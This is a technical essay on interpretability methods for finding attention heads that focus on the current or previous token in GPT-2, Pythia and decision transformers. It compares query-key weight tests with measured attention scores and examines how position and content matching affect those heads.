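GPT-2 needs an extra step because its layer normalization subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this treats one direction, the vector of all ones, differently from the others, so an arbitrary rotation would change the result. The extra step is to move the subtraction and the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices before rotating. The remaining normalization only rescales each vector by its length, which rotation doesn't change.

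Rotating the coordinate axes changes the diagonal ratio of A but not its trace, eigenvalues or Frobenius norm, and it does not affect the head's attention. In randomly chosen coordinates, the projection with c = 1 has an all-positive diagonal and a ratio of about 10.5, so it passes at r = 8 and fails at r = 20. If the first 64 axes lie exactly along the 64 dimensions that the head reads, the matrix has 64 ones and 704 zeros on its diagonal and only zeros off it. It then fails the sign condition at any r, because zero is not positive. Rotating these axes very slightly can make the 704 zeros positive while keeping the off-diagonal entries tiny, so the ratio can be made arbitrarily high.

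For matrices with an all-positive diagonal, the numerator of the ratio is the trace divided by d, which is fixed. Rotation can change only the denominator, by spreading the off-diagonal weight over many entries or concentrating it in a few. With evenly spread entries, the ratio of a GPT-2 head could not exceed about 10.5. The much higher ratios of the three Markov heads therefore depend on the coordinates GPT-2 uses.

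Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) found in *The underlying structures of self-attention* that a few columns of the query-key matrix have disproportionately large norms in models trained to predict the next token. This unevenness could contribute to a high diagonal ratio. If most of the off-diagonal weight sits in a few columns, the average off-diagonal entry is small for a given Frobenius norm, which raises the ratio. Their measurements are medians over layers, though, so they do not show whether the Markov heads have this structure.

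A random rotation can show how much of a head's ratio comes from the coordinates. Rotating a 768 × 768 matrix this way spreads its entries almost evenly, and the ratio becomes roughly 1.25 times the absolute value of the signal-to-noise ratio. For L0H5, the head's ratio would fall from 29.67 to no more than about 10.5, without any change in attention. The size of the drop would show how uneven the original matrix was, and the new value would be a better guide to the head's behaviour than the old one.

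Attention scores do not depend on the choice of axes, so a strong diagonal, which disappears under rotation, cannot be what makes a head attend to the current token. It could still be a real product of training and worth explaining as such, because the coordinates of a trained model may not be arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated evidence that individual coordinates have special significance in practice, contrary to the theory. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adjusts its step size for each dimension separately. A follow-up LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports that explanation.

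### Other ways to summarize the weights

Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to look for heads that match a token with similar tokens. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales it. They expanded the query-key matrix to have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. If most of the expanded matrix's eigenvalues are positive, groups of tokens tend to raise the scores of tokens in the same group. Random matrices have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, so a strong positive bias is unlikely to occur by chance.

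The sum of the eigenvalues equals the trace, which links this approach to Theorem 4.3. Dividing that sum by the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values gives a number that depends on neither the coordinates nor the scale. This ratio is 1 for any positive multiple of a projection and −1 for any negative multiple.

Elhage and colleagues stress that positive eigenvalues do not prove matching, because the eigenvectors need not be at right angles. For example, both eigenvalues of the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) are 1, yet the token vector (1, −1) scores −8 with itself and 10 with the vector (1, 1). The signal-to-noise ratio does detect this case, since dividing the trace of 2 by the Frobenius norm of about 10.1 gives only 0.2. Elhage and colleagues also point out that query-key weights are not comparable between different query vectors and that there is no clearly right way to normalize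 them. A single number for a head therefore hides differences between query tokens.

Saponati and colleagues measured symmetry instead. They split the query-key matrix A into a symmetric part, (A + Aᵀ)/2, and a skew-symmetric part, (A − Aᵀ)/2. A symmetric matrix gives the same attention score to token i attending to token j as to j attending to i. Their symmetry score compares the squared Frobenius norms of the two parts, and it is high for a symmetric matrix and near zero at the start of training. Encoder-only models such as BERT had consistently higher symmetry scores than models such as GPT that predict the next token.

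The symmetry score uses only Frobenius norms, so rotating the coordinates does not change it. (Saponati and colleagues' second measure, for the large columns, does depend on the coordinates because it compares individual rows and columns.) But symmetry is not a test for current-token attention, because a projection and its negative are equally symmetric, and the negative gives each token a lower attention score with itself than with most others.

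In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) compared the directions that different sets of weights use, ignoring the size of the weights. Their Projection Kernel sums the squared cosines of the angles between two subspaces. They used it mainly to find connections between heads in different layers, but one could also apply it to the query and key weights of a single GPT-2 head. The result would be 64 if both sets of weights used the same 64 dimensions and about 5.3 if they used unrelated random ones. It would not show whether a match raises or lowers the attention score.

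| Measure | Changes when the axes rotate? | Changes when A doubles? | Separates A from −A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal ratio with the sign condition | yes | no | yes |
| Trace | no | yes | yes |
| Trace divided by Frobenius norm | no | no | yes |
| Eigenvalue sum divided by sum of absolute values | no | no | yes |
| Symmetry score | no | no | no |
| Projection Kernel of query and key weights | no | no | no |

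The trace and the Frobenius norm together come closest to what Theorem 4.3 requires. When both are divided by √k, the trace gives the current token's average advantage and the Frobenius norm gives the noise that can offset it. For independent standard normal vectors and a known sequence length, these two numbers are usually enough to estimate the attention weight reasonably well.

### What real token vectors change

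The coordinates of real token vectors are correlated and differ in size. If the tokens are independent of one another and have covariance matrix Σ, the average advantage of the current token is tr(AΣ) instead of tr(A). The off-diagonal entries of A now affect the result because they multiply the covariances between coordinates, while the diagonal entries multiply the variances.

A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,056 off-diagonal entries, so weak correlations can add up. Suppose every diagonal entry is 1 and every off-diagonal entry has size 0.05, with the opposite sign to the correlation between its two coordinates. The diagonal ratio is 20, so the matrix passes the test at r = 8. But if the coordinates all have variance 1 and their correlations all have size 0.03, the diagonal contributes 768 to tr(AΣ) and the rest contributes −884. On average, tokens then score lower with themselves than with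 other tokens. This example ignores the rank limit and assumes an unfavorable arrangement of signs, but training shapes A and its inputs together, so we have no reason to expect random signs.

Bao and colleagues ran simulations with 128 dimensions and sequences of 40 tokens. Correlated coordinates made little difference to the overall trend, and the eigenvalues of the query-key matrix alone were a reasonable guide. But they generated the covariance matrix and the query-key matrix separately, which rules out the kind of alignment in the example.

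Coordinates can also differ greatly in scale. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues found that many modern language models have dimensions that take extreme values for most inputs. They looked at the last layer, whereas the Markov heads are in the first. Wherever such dimensions occur, a few entries of A matter far more than the rest, so an unweighted average of the entries is a poor summary.

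Tokens also depend on one another. Bao and colleagues modelled a text as a random walk, in which each token vector is the previous one plus random noise. Under that model, the expected score of the final token with token i is i times tr(W). If the trace is positive, this score rises steadily towards the end of the sequence, and the final token's lead over the token before it is only a small part of its total score. A positive trace therefore favours later tokens over earlier ones without singling out the current token.

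In the decision transformers that Zhao and colleagues had in mind, a linear layer converts each state into a vector, and successive states of a walking robot are very similar. If the layer's weights are independent standard normal numbers, the expected score between states s and s′ is (s · s′) tr(A), before position information and layer normalization. Suppose two successive states have equal length and a cosine of 0.99. If the current state's score with itself is 8, its expected score with the previous state is 7.92, and softmax would give the previous state 92% as much weight. Returns and actions pass through separate random layers, so their expected score with the current state is zero. A random embedding layer therefore does not produce the independent vectors that Theorem 4.3 assumes. By this calculation, a head with a strong positive trace attends to states that resemble the current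 one, including recent ones.

Layer normalization brings the inputs somewhat closer to the theorem's assumptions. Before applying its learned gains, it gives every vector a mean of 0 and the same length, which removes one source of variation in the scores. But because the mean is always 0, the head receives no information along one direction. Any part of A that acts only on that direction adds to the diagonal without affecting attention.

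Bias terms add preferences that are not in A at all. With biases b_Q and b_K, the score before division by √k is

(x_i W_Q + b_Q)(x_j W_K + b_K)ᵀ = x_i A x_jᵀ + x_i W_Q b_Kᵀ + b_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ + b_Q b_Kᵀ.

The second and fourth terms are the same for every attended token j, so softmax cancels them. The third term varies with j but not with i, so it raises or lowers a token's score no matter which token is attending. If it is large enough, it could draw every token's attention to the same token, however strong the diagonal of A. Elhage and colleagues note that biases can be folded into the weights by adding a coordinate that always equals 1. The third term would then become a single extra row of the query-key matrix and have little effect on the average of more than half a million off-diagonal entries.

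Position information is the last thing missing from the theorem. Trockman and Kolter had already made a similar calculation with positions included, two years before Theorem 4.3 appeared at ICML. They took A to be random noise plus β times the identity matrix and added fixed position vectors to standard normal token vectors. If P is the matrix whose rows are the position vectors, the expected scores are

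βd I + β P Pᵀ.

The first part favours the current token, as in Theorem 4.3. The second part gives a high score to any pair of positions with similar vectors. Nearby positions have similar vectors in the sinusoidal scheme that Trockman and Kolter used, so the head also tends to attend to the current token's neighbours.

The first part assumes that every other token has an unrelated embedding, but words repeat in real text. If "the" occurs five times, all five copies enter GPT-2 with the same token embedding, so the content part of the score is the same for each. Only the terms that involve position can distinguish the current copy from the earlier four.

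## How is focus on the current or previous token measured from attention patterns?

The most direct way to find out where a head attends is to run the model and read the attention weights. These weights already include the effects of bias terms, position vectors and repeated words, so researchers don't need to estimate those effects separately. But the weights depend on the input, and researchers still have to choose which ones to average and how high the average must be for a head to count as focused on the current or previous token.

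### Averaging the diagonal

The simplest score for a current-token head is the mean of the diagonal of its attention pattern:

(p_11 + p_22 + … + p_TT) / T.

For "the cat sat", the toy head's attention weights on the current token are 1, 0.89 and 0.85, so its mean-diagonal score is their average, 0.91. The corresponding score for a previous-token head is the average of the T − 1 entries just below the diagonal.

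Yamagiwa and colleagues computed the mean-diagonal score for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They drew 100 tokens at random, wrote the sequence out twice to get 200 tokens, and averaged the results over 128 such sequences. They drew only from token IDs 0 to 20,000, because tokens with higher IDs tend to be rarer. Instead of setting a cutoff, they labelled the ten highest-scoring heads "identity heads":

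| Head | Mean-diagonal score |
|---|---|
| L0H3 | 0.966 |
| L0H1 | 0.918 |
| L1H11 | 0.900 |
| L0H4 | 0.826 |
| L0H5 | 0.639 |
| L4H7 | 0.358 |
| L0H10 | 0.235 |
| L3H2 | 0.197 |
| L3H6 | 0.192 |
| L3H0 | 0.163 |

The label therefore applies both to a head that puts nearly all its attention on the current token and to one that puts about a sixth there. The previous-token scores also vary widely, from 0.988 for L4H11 to 0.533 for the next head and 0.330 for the tenth. L3H2 and L3H6 are in the top ten on both lists.

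In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) call a head diagonal if at least 40% of its total attention weight lies on the main diagonal. Since each row sums to 1, this share equals the mean-diagonal score. Applying the same cutoff to GPT-2 small on Yamagiwa and colleagues' input would give five current-token heads and six previous-token heads.

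Súkeník and colleagues measured attention on real text and code from stories, Shakespeare, Wikipedia articles and Python programs. In GPT-2 medium, 6% of heads were diagonal (about 23 of 384), compared with 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B (about 6 of 1,024) and 9.5% in Gemma 7B (about 43 of 448). The Llama figure is low partly because most of that model's heads attend to an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives much attention but contributes little content. Diagonal heads make up more than a tenth of the model's remaining heads.

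Some heads divide their weight between two patterns. Súkeník and colleagues label these heads separately if the two patterns together hold at least 60% of the weight and each holds a large enough share of that joint weight (at least 10% in their example). L3H2 in GPT-2 small would just qualify as a mixture, with scores of 0.197 for current-token attention and 0.408 for previous-token attention.

An average can also hide differences between tokens. A score of 0.4 could mean that every token puts 40% of its attention on itself, or that 40% of tokens put all their attention on themselves and the rest put none. Reporting the share of tokens that put more than half their attention on themselves would distinguish the two cases.

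### Short sequences raise the score

Tokens near the start of a sequence have few others to attend to. If a head spreads its attention evenly, token i gives itself a weight of 1/i, and the mean-diagonal score is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) / T.

Even attention gives an average current-token score of 0.29 for 10 tokens and 0.03 for 200, although the head has no preference for the current token. The table also gives the previous-token score for even attention and the current-token score of a head that attends only to the first token.

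| Tokens | Even attention: current-token score | Even attention: previous-token score | All weight on first token: current-token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 1,024 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

A head with completely even attention on a 10-token sentence would rank seventh in the list for GPT-2 small, ahead of L0H10. We can correct for this by subtracting the even-attention score b and rescaling, which gives (score − b)/(1 − b). A score of 0.5 then becomes 0.29 for 10 tokens and 0.48 for 200, and the toy head's score drops from 0.91 to 0.78. Another option is to leave the early rows out of the average.

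Neither correction makes scores from different lengths fully comparable, because the current token still has more competitors in a longer text.

### Comparing the target with other positions

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, divided a head's attention to a target by a baseline for attention elsewhere. The paper prints this ratio, called selectivity, as

selectivity = attention to the target positions / (1/(T − k)),

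where k is the number of target positions. Xu calculated it for six kinds of target, including the current token, the previous token and the first token. A head gets the label of the target with the highest selectivity, provided that it is at least 30.

The input was 2,000 synthetic sequences of 256 tokens. In each, a random pair of tokens A B appears once, and A appears again at the end. Xu measured attention from that final A, so the labels are based on one row of the attention pattern rather than the whole diagonal. This avoids the short-sequence bias, because the last token can attend to 255 earlier tokens.

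With T = 256 and a single target, the printed baseline is 1/255, so selectivity cannot exceed 255, which requires a head to put all its attention on the target. Yet Xu reports previous-token selectivities of 27,776, 81,792 and 23,634 for one head in each of three models, and about 98 million for a head in a fourth.

The likely explanation is that Xu's code divides by the head's measured attention to other positions, not by a constant 1/255. In the same paper, a table for a smaller model lists measured baselines of 0.003 to 0.004, and the text beside it defines selectivity using that baseline. Xu also mentions baseline attention values too small for 16-bit arithmetic to represent, but 1/255 is large enough to represent.

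If a head puts weight p on the target, the other 255 positions receive an average of (1 − p)/255 each. Selectivity is then 255p/(1 − p), which has no upper limit.

| Weight on the target | Selectivity, printed formula | Selectivity, measured baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 28 |
| 50% | 128 | 255 |
| 90% | 230 | 2,295 |
| 99% | 252 | 25,245 |
| 99.9% | 255 | 254,745 |

On this reading, a selectivity of 27,776 corresponds to an attention weight of 99.1%, and a selectivity of 81,792 to 99.7%. A threefold difference in selectivity can therefore reflect a difference of less than one percentage point in attention weight. The head with a selectivity of 98 million would leave less than three millionths of its weight for all other positions.

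The choice of baseline matters much less at the cutoff, where a selectivity of 30 requires a weight of 11.8% under the printed formula and 10.5% with the measured baseline. Either way, Xu's label requires much less weight than the 40% label. For example, L0H10 in GPT-2 small puts an average weight of 23.5% on the current token. If its weight at the end of a 200-token sequence matched that average, its selectivity would be 47 under the printed formula and 61 with the measured baseline, so it would pass Xu's cutoff but fail the 40% test.

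### How many heads attend to the current or previous token?

Xu counted both kinds in three models. The 124M model has the same architecture as GPT-2 small but was trained separately on different data, so heads with the same number in the two models do not correspond. The other two models belong to Pythia, a series that the research group EleutherAI released for studying training.

Xu first ranked heads by how much their outputs varied across the test sequences, summed over training. The counts in the table include only the highest-ranked heads.

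| Model | Total heads | Heads classified | Current token | Previous token | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 144 | top 30 | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | top 30 | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | top 30 | 9 | 14 | 3 |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | top 80 | 18 | 25 | 20 |

These counts are minimums for each whole model, because lower-ranked heads could also qualify. At least 10% of heads in the 124M model, 8% in Pythia 160M and 5% in Pythia 410M attend selectively to the current token. For the previous token, the minimum is about 6% in all three models.

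The ranking also affects which kinds of heads appear in the top 30. None of the top 30 heads in the 124M model has the first-token label, yet Xu reports elsewhere that 29 of that model's 144 heads (about 20%) meet the criterion for it. A head that always reads the first token ranks low because its output is nearly the same each time, while a current-token head ranks higher because its output changes with the current token. The 14 current-token heads among the top 30 therefore do not imply that nearly half of all heads are of this kind.

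To test whether the labels depend on the chosen row, Xu repeated the classification for the 124M model at five positions between 50 and 255. Eleven of the 14 current-token heads and seven of the nine previous-token heads kept their labels. Most of the changes were between those two labels.

The cutoff could also have caused some of the changes. If T counts only the tokens visible at each position, a selectivity of 30 at position 50 requires a weight of 60% under the printed formula, or 37.5% with the measured baseline. A head that always put 20% of its weight on the current token would pass at position 255 but fail at position 50.

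### Detecting lines and grouping whole patterns

*On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers* (Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues, 2020) presented an early score for how close attention is to the diagonal. The score penalizes each attention weight in proportion to its distance from the diagonal.

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, looked for diagonal lines anywhere in the attention pattern. They marked every weight above a threshold, then calculated the share of marked entries whose neighbour one row down and one column to the right was also marked. They selected heads with a share above 0.3.

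This score does not separate current-token heads from previous-token heads. On 200 tokens, a perfect current-token head scores 0.995 and a perfect previous-token head scores 0.99. Nguyen and colleagues also select "copy heads", whose attention patterns contain short diagonal lines far from the main diagonal. They use the term "anchor heads" only for heads that attend to the current token, and show an example from the last layer of the language model Qwen3-8B.

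Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) used no predefined patterns in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*. They treated attention patterns as 256 × 256 images and trained a vision model to fill in hidden patches. The 72 million training images came from three sizes of StarCoder2, a language model for code, as it completed Java programs. The vision model converts each image into a list of 512 numbers. For each head separately, they compressed each list to eight numbers with UMAP, a method designed to keep similar items close together. They then grouped the compressed lists with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters without a preset number of them.

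The clusters included patterns with diagonal bands, vertical lines and nested squares. Many heads produced several kinds of pattern, so a single label such as "current-token head" can be too simple. But the method does not count current-token heads, because clusters have no built-in meaning and do not correspond across heads. It may also be too coarse to distinguish attention to the current token from attention to the previous one, since the two appear as diagonal lines only one cell apart. Katzy and colleagues found patterns with diagonal lines in different places within a single cluster, and they regard this tolerance as a strength.

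### Where the weight test disagrees

We can use the measured scores to check the diagonal ratio against actual attention. Here are Zhao and colleagues' ratios and Yamagiwa and colleagues' mean-diagonal scores for the first-layer heads of GPT-2 small whose query-key matrices have an all-positive diagonal.

| Head | Diagonal ratio | Markov head? | Mean-diagonal score | Rank among all 144 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
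| L0H3 | 7.63 | no | 0.966 | 1 |
| L0H1 | 23.61 | yes | 0.918 | 2 |
| L0H4 | 6.54 | no | 0.826 | 4 |
| L0H5 | 29.67 | yes | 0.639 | 5 |
| L0H10 | 23.7 | yes | 0.235 | 7 |

L0H3 and L0H4 fail the weight test, even though they have the highest and fourth-highest mean-diagonal scores in the model. With a 40% cutoff, four first-layer heads attend to the current token on this input. Two of them, L0H1 and L0H5, pass the weight test. L0H10 also passes, although it puts less than a quarter of its attention on the current token.

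Within this group, heads with a higher ratio tend to attend less to the current token (rank correlation −0.6), but five heads are too few to establish a trend.

The sign condition works much better on its own. The five first-layer heads with an all-positive diagonal are the same five that rank in the top ten of all heads by mean diagonal score. Five heads chosen at random from the layer's 12 would have a 1 in 792 chance of matching that set. L0H9, which fails the sign condition despite its fairly high ratio, is not in the top ten. Requiring a high ratio therefore makes the test worse in this layer. This may not hold in later layers, for which Zhao and colleagues' table gives no ratios.

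The repeated input explains much of L0H5's low score. In the second half of each sequence, every token has an earlier copy, and L0H5 gives these copies an average weight of 0.703. If this average covers only the second half, the current token gets at most 0.297 there on average. The first half must then average at least 0.98 to produce an overall score of 0.639. L0H5 therefore attends almost entirely to the current token when there is no earlier copy, as its high ratio suggests.

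Repetition cannot explain L0H10's result in the same way, because the first half would average only 0.47 even if the head's tokens gave themselves no weight in the second half. Repetition also doesn't explain why the weight test rejects L0H3, whose score is high despite the repeated tokens. L0H3 is a false negative of the weight test, at least on this input.

The scores do not establish what these heads do in Zhao and colleagues' decision transformers, whose inputs are not words. They plotted attention heatmaps for one Markov head and one non-Markov head in these models, which shows a contrast between the two but does not test the ratio across all 12 heads. Computing the mean-diagonal score of every first-layer head on decision-transformer sequences would test this. On a 60-token sequence, a head with even attention would score 0.08.

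### Random tokens and natural text

Random tokens make a test easy to control. In 100 random draws from about 20,000 token IDs, the expected number of matching pairs is only about 0.25, so nearly all repetition is deliberate. Random tokens also remove grammar and meaning. L0H3 still scores 0.966 on them, so its attention to the current token does not depend on a sensible context.

A low score on random tokens is harder to interpret, because the head may need context that the input lacks. Katzy and colleagues tested random tokens and found few recognizable structures in the attention patterns. The nested squares they had seen with Java code did not appear. Their finding concerns attention patterns in general, but it shows how much a head's behaviour on random input can differ from its behaviour on real input.

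Common tokens also have far more influence on the average in natural text than in random tokens. A uniform draw is equally likely to pick a rare word fragment or a comma, whereas commas and words like "the" make up much of an English paragraph. Suppose a head puts 95% of its weight on the current token for most token types but only 20% for a small set of very common ones. Its score would be close to 0.95 on random tokens, but about 0.58 on a text where the common tokens make up half the total.

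The anchor head in Qwen3-8B suggests that attention along the diagonal can differ between tokens. On a worked logic problem, the diagonal was strong mainly at informative words such as "Gary" and "round", while the symbols that structured the reasoning received much less attention. This is one head on one example, so it does not show how common the effect is.

The published counts can't be used to isolate the effect of the input, because the studies also differ in model or threshold. Yamagiwa and colleagues used random sequences and Súkeník and colleagues used real text, but they tested different models. Xu used synthetic sequences and a different threshold. A fair comparison would run the same model on both kinds of input at the same length and report a score for each head. It would also separate tokens that have an earlier copy from those that don't, since L0H5's average of 0.639 combines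 at least 0.98 for one group with at most 0.30 for the other.

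## Do these heads respond to position or to matching content?

A large positive diagonal in A raises the score between tokens with similar vectors, wherever they are in the text. The current token gets most of the attention because its vector matches itself exactly, so an earlier copy of the same token should score about as well. In GPT-2 small, the heads that pass the diagonal test overlap closely with those that other researchers have found to attend to earlier copies. Some heads do attend by position, but they work differently and tend to fail the test.

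### Why an earlier copy scores as well

If A is the identity matrix, the simplest matrix with a strong diagonal, the score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors divided by √k. The distance between the tokens affects this score only if their vectors contain position information.

Theorem 4.3 does not show whether a head responds to position or to matching content, because its token vectors are all independent. If an earlier token has the same vector as the current one, its expected score is also tr(A), and softmax gives both tokens the same weight.

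Let t stand for token embeddings and p for position vectors. In the first layer of GPT-2, leaving out layer normalization and biases, the current token at position i outscores an earlier copy at position j by

(t_i + p_i) A (p_i − p_j)ᵀ / √k.

The token embeddings of the two copies cancel, and the position vectors can break the tie in favour of either copy.

Suppose a head with d = 4, k = 4 and the matrix A equal to the identity processes the text "A B A". The first two coordinates of each vector hold the token, with "A" as (2, 0) and "B" as (0, 2), and the last two hold the position, as points on a unit circle at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. Without the position vectors, the final "A" scores 4 with each "A" and 0 with "B". Dividing by √4 gives 2, 0 and 2, and softmax then gives weights of 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. With the position vectors, the final "A" scores 5 with itself but only 4.5 with the first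 "A", because their positions are 60 degrees apart and the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5.

| Length of position vectors | Weight on first "A" | Weight on "B" | Weight on current "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

Every row has the same query-key matrix, so the diagonal test gives the same result for each. But the head in the first row responds only to content, while the head in the last row responds mostly to position and gives the earlier copy hardly more weight than "B".

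If the last two diagonal entries of A are −1 instead of 1, a token's score is lower when its position is nearby. With position vectors of length 1, the first "A" then gets 0.53 and the current one gets 0.41. This matrix fails the sign condition, but in GPT-2 tokens and positions share the same 768 coordinates, so the same effect could still occur with an all-positive diagonal.

### The overlap with duplicate-token heads

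In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model can solve this task, which they call indirect object identification, by detecting that "John" occurs twice and choosing the other name. To find the heads responsible, they replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names and let the change reach only chosen later parts of the model. They then measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" fell.

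Wang and colleagues' explanation involves 26 heads, including a few duplicate-token heads. At the second "John", these heads attend to the first one and pass on information about its position. Later heads use that information to reduce attention to "John" when the model chooses a name. Induction heads, which detect repeats by a different mechanism, contribute to the same signal. Changing the position information in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads reduced the model's preference for "Mary" at least 88% as much as intervening on the later heads directly. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of the effect of that direct intervention. Duplicate-token heads therefore find the earlier token by its content and pass on its position.

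The model's answers also depend on detecting repeats. GPT-2 small normally ranks the wrong name above the right one in 0.7% of cases. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well, the rate rose to 23.4%.

L0H1 and L3H0 were identified as duplicate-token heads. To check that this was not specific to the sentences used, the researchers wrote out 100 random tokens twice and measured each head's attention from the second copy of a token to the first. L0H1 and L3H0 were among the three highest-scoring heads.

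L0H10 is a weaker case. Wang and colleagues call it a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head because it also noticeably attends to the tokens between the two names. It did not stand out on random tokens. On web text, it attends strongly to the current token, but it attends to the earlier occurrence when the current token is a repeated name. Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced L0H10 in their own test on repeated random tokens with L0H5, which had the highest duplicate-token score in the model.

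There is therefore some earlier evidence that all three Markov heads in the first layer are duplicate-token heads. The evidence is clear for L0H1 and L0H5, but for L0H10 it mainly concerns names. If the two clear cases were a random pair from the layer's 12 heads, the chance that both would be Markov heads is 1 in 22. The high diagonal ratio made the test worse at finding current-token heads in this layer, but it may be more useful for finding heads that match copies.

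Wang and colleagues listed as a check they had not done whether the query-key matrices of their duplicate-token heads match token embeddings with themselves. The high diagonal ratios of L0H1 and L0H5 are consistent with such matching. One could test this directly by calculating t A tᵀ for every token embedding t and comparing it with the scores between different tokens.

When a token appears more than once, these heads differ in which copy they favor. In Yamagiwa and colleagues' repeated sequences, a head's average weight on the current token can't exceed 1 in the first half. This limits the possible values for the second half, where the tokens have copies. The row for L0H5 uses the head's measured weight on the copy instead of these limits.

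| Head | Diagonal ratio | Mean-diagonal score | Weight on the current token when it has a copy | Weight on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H3 | 7.63 | 0.966 | at least 0.93 | at most 0.07 |
| L0H1 | 23.61 | 0.918 | at least 0.84 | at most 0.16 |
| L0H4 | 6.54 | 0.826 | at least 0.65 | at most 0.35 |
| L0H5 | 29.67 | 0.639 | at most 0.30 | 0.70 |

A head that matched only content would give the current token and its copy equal weight, and none of these four heads does. L0H1 gives the current token at least five times as much weight as the copy, while L0H5 gives the copy more than twice as much weight as the current token. Both pass the diagonal test. L0H3, which fails it, responds least to the copy. Position therefore affects all four heads, but the diagonal ratio does not show whether it favors the current token or the copy.

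The distance between copies may explain why L0H1's limit is only 0.16 even though it is a duplicate-token head. The copies in this test are 100 tokens apart, while the repeated names in Wang and colleagues' sentences are separated by only a few. Nearby positions have similar vectors in GPT-2, so p_i − p_j is small and the tie should be closer. If this is right, L0H1's attention to a copy should fall as the distance grows.

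Xu's current-token heads also favour the current token over an earlier copy of it. The final token in Xu's synthetic sequences always has such a copy, and the screen scores attention to it separately, so the 14 heads labelled as current-token heads in the 124M model must have scored higher for the current token.

Evidence from BERT, which has no causal mask, supports the matching-content explanation. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plotted each head's queries and keys together so that closer points generally meant higher scores. In some heads, the queries and keys overlapped heavily, and tokens typically attended to themselves and to other instances of the same token. This would be expected if a head gives each token a query and a key that are nearly the same. The paper identified these patterns by inspecting the plots and individual sentences, so it does not report how evenly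 the heads divided attention between copies.

### Similar states in control tasks

States rarely repeat exactly in the control tasks that Zhao and colleagues studied, because a simulated robot's state is a list of continuous measurements. But the earlier calculation for decision transformers showed that a head with a strong positive trace also attends to states that resemble the current one, to a degree that depends on the correlation between states.

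Let x and y be the vectors of two states, with coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. If matching coordinates have correlation ρ and different coordinates are uncorrelated, the expected score before division by √k is

E[x A yᵀ] = Σ_a Σ_b A_ab E[x_a y_b] = ρ tr(A).

The current state's expected score with itself therefore exceeds its expected score with the other state by (1 − ρ) tr(A)/√k. The ratio of the two expected scores is 1/ρ, which exceeds Zhao and colleagues' threshold of r = 8 only if the correlation ρ is below 0.125.

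The table shows what this means for 20 time steps of return, state and action, ending at the current state. Its values are based only on average scores, assuming that the correlation between states m steps apart is ρ^m and that returns and actions are unrelated to states. A self-score of 8 corresponds to the projection with c = 1 in the earlier calculation, and 28.5 is the rough estimate for L0H5.

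| Correlation between successive states | Self-score 8: current state | Self-score 8: previous state | Self-score 28.5: current state | Self-score 28.5: previous state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% | 2% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 51% | 23% | 94% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 9% | 24% | 18% |

At a correlation of 0.99, even the head with the larger self-score puts three quarters of its attention on earlier states. Attention declines smoothly with distance because older states are less similar to the current one. On a heatmap, the head would appear to favor recent states, although the query-key matrix contains no information about time.

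A head that matches similar states can stop looking like a recency head when states repeat. A walking robot repeats its movements, so its state one full stride ago may be closer to its current state than its state half a stride ago. The head would then show a second attention peak one stride back.

Zhao and colleagues' heatmap shows strong attention to the current state even before fine-tuning, when the embedding layer is still random. Matching by similarity could also explain this, because decision transformers usually add a time-step vector to every token. If these vectors start out independent and contribute as much variance as the states do, a correlation of 0.99 between successive states falls to about 0.5. According to the table, that is low enough for the current state to dominate. The return at the same time step shares the time vector, so it should also gain some attention. The heatmap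 alone therefore cannot separate the effect of the Markov head's diagonal from that of the time vectors.

### Attention by position with learned position vectors

A text that repeats one token shows why a head needs position information to single out the current or previous token. Without position information, every token starts with the same vector, so all scores are equal. Each head then averages identical vectors, so the next layer receives identical vectors too. Attention therefore stays even in every layer, although the causal mask lets each token attend to a different number of tokens.

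GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions. These vectors form a helix when projected onto their three main directions, so neighbouring positions have very similar vectors. This makes it hard for a head to pick out the previous token by matching its position vector. For example, on a circle with one turn per 1,024 positions, the cosine between neighbouring vectors is 0.99998. A head that scored position i − 1 highest would score positions i and i − 2 almost as high.

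Early previous-token heads such as L2H2 combine two effects. They give later tokens higher scores, and the causal mask removes everything after the current token, so this effect alone would favour the current token. But the heads also lower the score of any token whose vector matches the current token's, including the current token itself, which leaves the previous token with the highest score.

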